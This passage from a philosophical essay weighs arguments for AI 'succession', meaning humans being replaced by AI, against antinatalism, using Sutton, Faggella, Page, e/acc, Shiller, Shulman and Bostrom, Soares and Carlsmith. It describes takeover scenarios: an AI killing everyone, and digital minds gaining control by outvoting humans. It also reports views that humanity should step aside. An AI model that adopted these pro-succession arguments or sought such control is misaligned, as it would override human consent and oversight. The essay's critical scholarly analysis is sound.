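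Patel suggested a middle way, in which we would treat AIs as parents treat their children. Parents don't plan their children's careers, but they do try to raise them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any values we can all agree on, and proposed that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This principle is attractive, but it conflicts with the claim that succession is inevitable. People might be free to decide whether to augment themselves, but they could not decline to live in a world run by minds that had surpassed them. VHEMT does not have this problem, because a few couples who refused to join could keep humanity going.

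Sutton is also helping to bring succession about. Constantin (July 2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton had left John Carmack's company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research and publishing firm Emerj, discusses human disappearance more openly than Sutton does. He said on a TechTarget podcast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches humans in all areas, would probably soon leave humanity "attenuated", so that "we would fade out". In *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Sutner also quotes him as doubting that we will have much control over this but hoping for "a nice way of bowing out". It is less clear what would make it nice, though he discussed one comfortable possibility,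 posthuman bliss in advanced simulations, with the journalist Koetsier in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*.

His main concern is what comes after humanity. In the definition that Sutner quotes, a "worthy successor" surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently)" moral value. In his essay *A Worthy Successor*, he turns this into a test of preference, saying the successor should be so capable and valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, run the government and decide the future of life.

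Faggella thinks a worthy successor must above all be conscious and autopoietic. It must be conscious because otherwise nobody would be there to enjoy or value anything. In biology, "autopoietic" describes a system that makes and maintains itself. Faggella uses it for a being that keeps developing new powers and new kinds of value instead of pursuing one fixed goal. He calls the whole range of powers by which life persists "potentia", a word he takes from the philosopher Spinoza.

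These conditions make his view less welcoming to AI than it sounds. By his standard, a superintelligence that took over would be a catastrophe if it weren't conscious or if it only made paperclips. Faggella therefore has strong reasons to oppose a race to build whatever AI comes first, and he has called for international governance of AGI, which puts him at odds with Sutton. He has also drawn up a three-by-three chart that sorts people by the future they want from AI and the methods they would use to get there, as Wood and Chace explain in the notes to their London Futurists podcast. Two people can both want a posthuman future while one wants strict controls and the other wants none.

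The weak point in Faggella's definition is the word "subsequently", which makes moral value follow from capability. A chess program doesn't gain moral value by getting better at chess, and we don't usually think that a brilliant person's life counts for more than a less intelligent person's. Requiring consciousness excludes the chess program, but Faggella still has to explain why a conscious being should matter more because it can do more.

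In January 2026, the writer Robert Wright interviewed Faggella and discussed whether he is a "successionist". Wright (2026), in *AI After Us*, also discussed the succession scenarios that we should avoid. Faggella's best answer to the charge of extinctionism is his image of "keeping the torch of life alive", by which he means a posthuman intelligence that could populate galaxies. The image presents succession as a way to continue life rather than end it. But the analogy is imperfect, because Faggella expects humans to fade, while a runner normally survives passing on a torch.

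In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who once held a similar view and now rejects it, reads Faggella as saying that we have a moral duty to create a superior species "and then step aside". That claim is stronger than what Faggella said on the podcast, where he hoped for a graceful exit from something he thought we could hardly control. If Faggella does believe we have this duty, he is committed to the claim that humans should disappear, at least once a worthy successor exists.

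In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium on the "posthuman transition" in San Francisco. He wrote on LinkedIn that the guests included founders of AI companies worth up to $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". Tangermann, in *Perchance to Dream*, quotes him as saying that people at the big labs know AGI "is likely to end humanity" but don't talk about it. The guest list is evidence that influential people are interested in the subject, though some of them may have come to argue. Faggella also interviews researchers about which posthuman minds "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity", as he puts it in his introduction to an interview with Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind.

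### Page, Musk and "speciesism"

The best-known defence of succession comes from Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, though he has hardly defended it in public. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls a long argument between Page and Elon Musk at a party in Napa Valley. Tegmark summarises Page's view as "digital life is the natural and desirable next step in the cosmic evolution". Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if we let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking how he could be so sure that digital life would not destroy everything we care about. Page accused Musk of being "speciesist", of treating some forms of life as inferior just because they were made of silicon and not carbon.

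Walter Isaacson tells a similar story in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023). In his version, Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light that we should not let go out. Page thought this sentimental, since consciousness in a machine would be just as valuable, and Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human. Isaacson places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013, and the New York Times at the one in 2015. Musk has often told the story himself, and it makes him look good, so we should be careful about Page's exact words. Tegmark, who admires both men, is the better witness. (Musk's "bootloader" post of October 2026 sounds a good deal more like Page than like the Musk of these stories.)

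The word "speciesism" normally refers to prejudice against animals, and Page's use of it is fair up to a point. If a machine could think and feel as we do, what it is made of would be a poor reason to ignore its interests. But respecting someone's interests doesn't require giving them control of the world. We can regard the people of another country as our moral equals and still object if they abolish our country. Musk also worried that the machines might not preserve what makes life worth living, and Page's accusation doesn't address this because the worry isn't about silicon.

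### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants to speed up technology, especially AI. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, then known only as "Beff Jezos", helped found it in 2022. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and the pseudonymous writer bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They added that intelligence and consciousness would have to move to non-biological substrates to spread to the stars.

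Torres would class this as at least extinction neutralism, and the wording does express indifference about whether the future is biological, but not hostility to biology. The founders' programme is to spread intelligence and consciousness as far as possible, so a universe with neither would be the worst outcome they could imagine. This distinguishes them from efilists, though it offers little assurance that humans will survive.

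Their argument for speeding up comes from physics. They claim that matter with energy flowing through it tends to organise itself in ways that capture and use more energy. Life does this, intelligent life does it better, and a civilisation of machines would do it better still. They tell readers to stop fighting this "thermodynamic will of the universe". The argument has the same problem as Sutton's cosmic stages. If physics guarantees the result, it doesn't need a movement to promote it. Otherwise, we need some other reason to think the result is good. Using more energy isn't enough, since a forest fire does that too.

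### Who claims what

| | Will it happen? | Would it be good? | Should humans help? | Should humans disappear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Yes | Yes | Yes | They should bow out once they can't contribute |
| De Garis | Probably, unless opponents win a war | Yes, with misgivings | Yes | Not a goal, but a risk worth taking |
| Schmidhuber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not claimed |
| Sutton | Yes, through AIs or augmented humans | It can be, and we should think positively | Yes | Not claimed, though he accepts that it may happen |
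| Faggella | Probably, once AGI exists | Only if the successor is worthy | Yes, by making sure that it is worthy | He expects it and wants it to be gentle |
| Page, according to others | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes, by leaving AIs free | Not reported |
| E/acc's founders | Yes | Yes | Yes, as fast as possible | Not claimed |

Nobody in the table wants human extinction for its own sake. Moravec and Faggella come closest, but both make humanity's end depend on something better arriving. If AI turned out to be impossible, nobody in the table would have a reason to want humanity to end, whereas Benatar and VHEMT would want it just as much.

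### More minds or fewer

Successionists can therefore all reply that they want more minds, and greater ones, whereas antinatalists think the world is better with fewer minds and ideally with none.

Benatar's best outcome is close to Faggella's worst, and vice versa. If a burst of radiation sterilised the Earth, Benatar would regret the killing but consider the empty planet an improvement, while Faggella would see the loss of nearly everything he cares about. Faggella would be delighted if conscious machines filled the galaxy, but Benatar would have to say that every one of them had been harmed by being created.

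The reply is much weaker against the comparison with VHEMT. Knight wanted fewer human minds, not fewer minds overall, and he may well have expected more conscious life on Earth as a result.

AI succession might not produce more minds, either. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander points out that a society of AIs might be more like a hive mind than a nation. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals. If one vast intelligence replaced eight billion people, there would be far fewer minds than there are now, and the successionist's case would depend entirely on that one mind being greater.

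The reply is also about what happens after we are gone. A tenant facing eviction has little reason to care whether the landlord plans to leave the flat empty or move in a larger family. Similarly, the value of the future minds, however great, does not answer Torres's objection to how they would come to replace us.

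## Total value, consent and the character of the successors

A successionist can meet Torres's objection by renouncing force. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial beings with better lives can have the planet's resources. But Shiller rules out suicide and imposing extinction on living people against their wishes. Humans would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last until no humans remained. He thinks the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have their artificial offspring for company.

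Shiller makes two assumptions about technology. Engineers will be able to build minds that match ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love. They will also find it fairly easy to leave out ageing, cruelty and the other defects we inherited from evolution. (On how badly evolution served us, he refers readers to Benatar.)

Shiller's moral premise is that we should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if our choice changes who will exist. Most people already accept the negative version. They think it is wrong to keep heating the climate for a small gain, even though many of the people who will suffer from it would never have existed otherwise. Shiller argues that the positive version follows. If our choices determine who will exist, we can't make any particular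 future person worse off. We can only bring about a worse-off group instead of a better-off one, and a reason to avoid the worse-off group is equally a reason to choose the better-off one. He concludes that if artificial beings would be much better off than humans, we should choose them.

One way to resist this is to explain the climate case differently. Perhaps we owe whoever comes after us a life that is good enough, and a ruined climate would deny many people that. Such a duty makes pollution wrong but gives us no reason to replace people whose lives are good with beings whose lives are better. Its drawback is that we could make future people much less happy without violating it, as long as their lives stayed good enough.

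Shiller's conclusion is milder than the word "extinction" suggests. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" to do, but leaves open whether it is a duty and allows that people may have a right to biological children. He also accepts that a sceptic could take the argument as proof that one of its assumptions is false. In a footnote, however, he finds it about as plausible that we should also eradicate all animal life, because wild animals suffer so much. This conflicts with VHEMT's aim of having humans make room for those animals.

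### Adding up the worlds

The total view, on which an outcome is better if it contains more total wellbeing, leads to replacement more directly. Suppose the world has 100 units of resources. A person uses 10 units and has a wellbeing of 5, while a digital mind has the same wellbeing but uses only 1 unit. The world could then support ten people, with a total wellbeing of 50, or a hundred digital minds, with 500. An even split of resources would support five people and fifty digital minds, with 275. Each unit that goes to a person instead of a digital mind lowers the total, so the total view favours full replacement.

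To see what Benatar's view implies, we have to count pleasure and pain separately. Suppose a mind with a wellbeing of 5 has 8 units of pleasure and 3 of pain, and a suffering mind has 3 of pleasure and 8 of pain.

| Who exists | Total wellbeing | Total pain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 50 | 30 |
| Five people and fifty minds | 275 | 165 |
| A hundred minds | 500 | 300 |
| A hundred suffering minds | −500 | 800 |
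| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

The total view ranks these worlds by wellbeing. Under Benatar's asymmetry, pleasures that nobody would have missed don't count in a world's favor, so if we add up the harms, his view ranks the worlds by pain. On his view, the empty world is best, and replacing ten people with a hundred equally happy minds makes things ten times worse. The world of suffering minds is the only one that both views rank the same, as the worst.

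This conflict would disappear if engineers could build minds that felt no pain. Benatar's argument implies that creating a life without any pain does no harm, so a hundred such minds would be no worse than an empty world and better than ten people. An antinatalist could therefore prefer painless successors to more human children, while seeing no need to create either.

If only harm to existing people counts, all five worlds rank equally, even the one full of suffering minds, provided the people alive today can live out their lives in comfort. If building the minds would leave those people worse off, the project is wrong on this view, however happy the minds would be. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that a strict version also gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change, so most people would reject it. A common amendment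 adds the intuition Benatar appeals to, that we should not create miserable lives but need not create happy ones. This would at least rule out creating the suffering minds.

The total view goes further than Shiller, who wants successors whose lives are significantly better than ours. The minds in the example are only cheaper to run. They need not even be as happy as people, because a hundred minds with a wellbeing of 0.6 each would still have a total of 60, compared with 50 for the ten people. The philosopher Owen Clifton makes a related objection in an abstract published by Queen's University. He argues that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia, so the total can't explain why losing a utopian future would be terrible but losing a dystopian one would not.

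### A small share for humans

As the world gets richer, keeping humans around takes a smaller share of its resources. With 1,000,000 units of resources, a million digital minds would have a total wellbeing of 5,000,000. Keeping the ten people would take 100 units and lower the total by 450, which is less than a hundredth of one per cent. The total view still implies that we should replace them. The loss is tiny compared with 5,000,000, but it equals the wellbeing of ninety digital minds who would never exist, and is nine times the wellbeing of the ten people we kept.

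Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider giving all resources to humans, all to digital minds, or 99.99% to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. That 0.01% is exactly the share the ten people need in the example. On the total view, the compromise of splitting resources this way is about 99.99% as good as full replacement. They think it might also be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything, because an economy of digital minds would be much richer than ours. Since nobody can be sure which moral theory is right, they suggest both sides should prefer the compromise to a gamble on total victory.

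Shiller similarly concedes that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity, so even his argument does not strictly require extinction. Benatar could not accept this compromise, because in his view every child born in those communities would be harmed by being born.

Making the compromise last is harder. Shulman and Bostrom call a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing a "super-beneficiary", and describe many ways to build one. For instance, evolution probably made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing and no single meal matters that much. Engineers could build minds whose pleasures were as intense as our worst pains. Once such minds existed, they would have claims of their own, so a duty to existing people would no longer favour humans.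 If the state paid everyone the same basic income and digital minds could copy themselves at will, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive.

An essay on the EA Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that the argument conflates one mind that outweighs a human with many minds that do so collectively. The difference matters in practice because we could limit how fast a population copies itself without treating any member as less important than a human. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that we would impose similar limits on people if they could have a baby every few minutes.

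They also suggest creating a large majority of happy minds who want to protect humans. As analogies, they list minorities that people already think it acceptable to protect at great expense, including the elderly, the British royal family and white rhinos. (Torres used the rhino to make the opposite point.) But they doubt that it is permissible to design a mind so that it is sure to agree to our terms, and many people would object to anyone who engineered human children that way.

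### Three ways to disappear

Humans also have to consent, and how much this matters depends on how humanity ends. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) applies T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if no principle that permits it could be justified to each person it affects. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two, because only existing people can have a complaint.

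If everyone freely chose to have no children, nobody would die early, and the only complaint left on her account would be the distress of living in a dwindling world. Killing everyone would be wrong even if something wonderful replaced us, because the happiness of future minds can't outweigh the complaints of the people who die to make room for them. This rules out the justification successionists favour most. She also excludes the loss of civilisation as a complaint, which removes one of the usual objections to succession.

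Gradual displacement is harder to judge because nobody has to decide to end humanity. In Shulman and Bostrom's account, it could start with companies making digital workers until each one's wage barely covers the cost of running it. Wages could then fall below what a human needs to live. People with no savings or state support would starve, which Finneron-Burns would condemn.

But succession could also be comfortable. Everyone could receive a generous income while machines make all the important decisions, and birth rates could drift down for two centuries until nobody is left. Nobody would die early. There might not even be much distress, if Danaher is right in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial heirs could give our lives more meaning by providing a "collective afterlife" of human-like lives that continue after ours. VHEMT's last generation would have no such heirs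 to comfort them.

People in this comfortable world could still complain that nobody asked for their consent. Losing all say in how the world is run is a burden on the living, so a contractualist could add it to Finneron-Burns's list. The complaint would be serious even if the machines governed well, just as it would be from citizens of a prosperous colony.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019), Simon Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek dispute the assumption that people who might never exist have no claims on us. If they are right, extinction wrongs the people it prevents from existing. But it is hard to see why the claims of possible humans should count if those of possible digital minds do not. Their objection could therefore help Shiller as much as his critics.

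*Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, by Kaczmarek and Beard, argues that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong our ancestors, because they sacrificed so much for posterity and we would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. This counts against VHEMT as well as successionism. A successionist could answer that AIs are posterity, though a soldier who died for his grandchildren's freedom may have had only human descendants in mind.

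### Who gets to refuse

Successionists have said little about how humanity would give its consent. Shiller rules out force but describes no vote or other procedure. He also respects reproductive freedom, but if even a small minority kept having children, the species would survive, and he would have to either abandon his plan or override their choice. Sutton wants change to be voluntary but thinks succession is inevitable. Faggella's call for international governance comes closest to a procedure because it would give governments a say, but governments could agree to a treaty without the consent of the people who would be displaced.

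A global referendum would be better than no vote at all. But a majority that voted to hand over the world would also give away the minority's share, and we don't normally think 51% of a town may give away everyone's houses.

VHEMT is much easier to defend on consent, since a few dissenting couples could defeat its plan, whereas perhaps a few thousand people could build a superintelligence without anyone else's agreement. Part of this advantage comes from VHEMT's poor prospects, since respecting everyone's choice is easy when the movement will never achieve extinction. But the difference would remain if both movements became popular. People who didn't join VHEMT could still have children even if it gained a million volunteers, whereas a million more AI engineers might leave everyone else without control over anything.

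Benatar's point that nobody consents to being born applies as much to the digital minds successionists would create as to babies. VHEMT avoids this problem because it would create nobody.

### Would the successors be worth having?

Shiller assumes that engineers will be able to choose what the successors are like. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) that they are on course to do so. He would count a future full of weird artificial minds having their own weird kinds of fun as a win, but he expects AI to leave the universe bleak and empty.

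He explains this with two parables. In one, space-faring humans meet the drones of an alien Ant Queen, who would gladly kill them for their resources if they were less powerful. The humans ask whether all sentient beings naturally care about other sentient beings. "No", the drones reply, "that's a you thing". In the other, engineers reassure themselves that their AI's values will at least be complex. The AI kills everyone and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows, no two alike, with no conscious being to watch them.

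The parables show that a mind could be clever, even sentient, without caring about anyone else, and that complexity is not the same as value. They don't show that this is likely, and Soares says that he is stating his position more than arguing for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, has a fuller argument, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out in a lecture at Stanford in 2024. It has two main parts:

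1. Intelligence does not bring good values with it. A chess program that gets better at chess never decides to help the meek instead.
2. Value is fragile. Two sets of values may agree about most choices in ordinary life, but they come apart when a very powerful mind rearranges everything to suit one of them. An AI with nearly the right values could therefore produce a world with almost nothing we care about.

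Carlsmith thinks this is plausible but not airtight. He notes that the second part, if we take it seriously enough, also applies to humans. A superintelligent version of your mother or your best friend might create a universe you found worthless. In any case, companies train AIs on human writing and try to give them good values, rather than picking them at random from all possible minds, so the probability of a bleak future depends on how well that training works.

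If Soares is right, succession would resemble antinatalism more in its outcome than in its principles. A universe of puppet shows contains no suffering, so Benatar would deplore the killing that led to it but could not call the result worse than an empty world. Pursuing succession would give Faggella the outcome he most wants to avoid.

### The charge of parochialism

Successionists can reply that human values are parochial too, and that we have no right to impose them on the future. The economist Robin Hanson makes a version of this reply. Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* quotes his complaint that people who worry about AI treat AIs as a hostile out-group because they are different. Hanson expects AIs to think roughly as we do, because companies will design them to fill jobs that humans used to do. He also expects our descendants' values to drift far from ours even without AI,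 as ours have drifted from those of the ancient Greeks. If he is right, it is favouritism to fear AIs more than we fear those descendants.

Carlsmith finds the first claim too quick. An employee can do a job well without sharing the employer's values, and the laws that deter people from murder may not deter AIs that have most of the power. He is more sympathetic to the second claim, but points out that if future humans would create a worthless world, we have reason to worry about them as well as about AIs. The fact that we are glad the Greeks did not fix our values does not answer this worry, because almost any being is glad to have the values it has. Beings devoted to maximising suffering would be equally glad that we had not interfered.

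The charge of parochialism also undermines the case for succession. Anyone who says that AIs would make the future better must be using some standard, and Faggella's requirement that successors be conscious is as much a human value as Musk's attachment to humanity. Soares accepts that his own ideal of caring about strange minds for their own sake is a human one, "written in our hearts" and not in the stars.

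A successionist could reply that there are moral truths which any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and act on, just as we expect alien mathematicians to agree with ours about prime numbers. If so, we could trust a superintelligence to have better values than we do. But we could not know in advance that it would approve of succession. It might agree with Benatar, as the machine in Metzinger's thought experiment does, and decline to create any successors.

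### Gentleness without surrender

In his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, Carlsmith rejects the idea that we must either control AIs or give way to them if we can't be sure they will share our values. In the opening essay, *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (Carlsmith 2024), he wishes that people could meet a new kind of mind with more wonder and less fear. His model is Craig Foster, a filmmaker who dived in a South African kelp forest every day until a wild octopus reached out and touched his hand. Carlsmith thinks that some AIs may be fellow creatures, as the octopus was, and that we should be ready to treat them with care even before we know whether they are conscious.

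Carlsmith compares Foster with Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska. Treadwell loved the bears and would not put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 one of them killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures and wrong to expect them to return the feeling. AIs will be harder to read than bears, because their makers train them to seem human. A being can deserve our sympathy and still be dangerous. This is often true of enemy soldiers, and we can pity them and still keep them from winning.

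Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, turns this attitude into something closer to a principle. ("Clippy" is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips.) He calls utilitarianism "omnicidal, too", at least in theory, because a sufficiently powerful utilitarian could always find a better use for the atoms in our bodies. In his view, a person is nicer than Clippy because they give other people's wishes some weight of their own, not because they prefer pleasure to paperclips. Someone who woke up among peaceful aliens with dull hobbies should leave them alone, even if he could put their planet to better use. This principle also counts against Shiller's argument from efficiency, since the planet Shiller would put to better use already belongs to us.

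Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who are kind, law-abiding and devoted to making paperclips. A liberal society would let them fill their own garages with paperclips, so a difference in values is not by itself a reason to suppress anyone. If they started killing their neighbours for metal, we could fight back. By the same reasoning, we might owe peaceful AIs a place in the world, but we would not be obliged to give up our own place to them.

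The principle would still allow some kinds of succession. Carlsmith's sect has been growing since the 1960s, and digital minds could multiply much faster. Shulman and Bostrom note that if each digital mind had a vote, democratic principles would soon entitle them to political control, including control over property. They suggest that anyone who copies himself might have to share a single vote with his copies. Without such a rule, AIs could take over from humanity peacefully and legally by winning an election.
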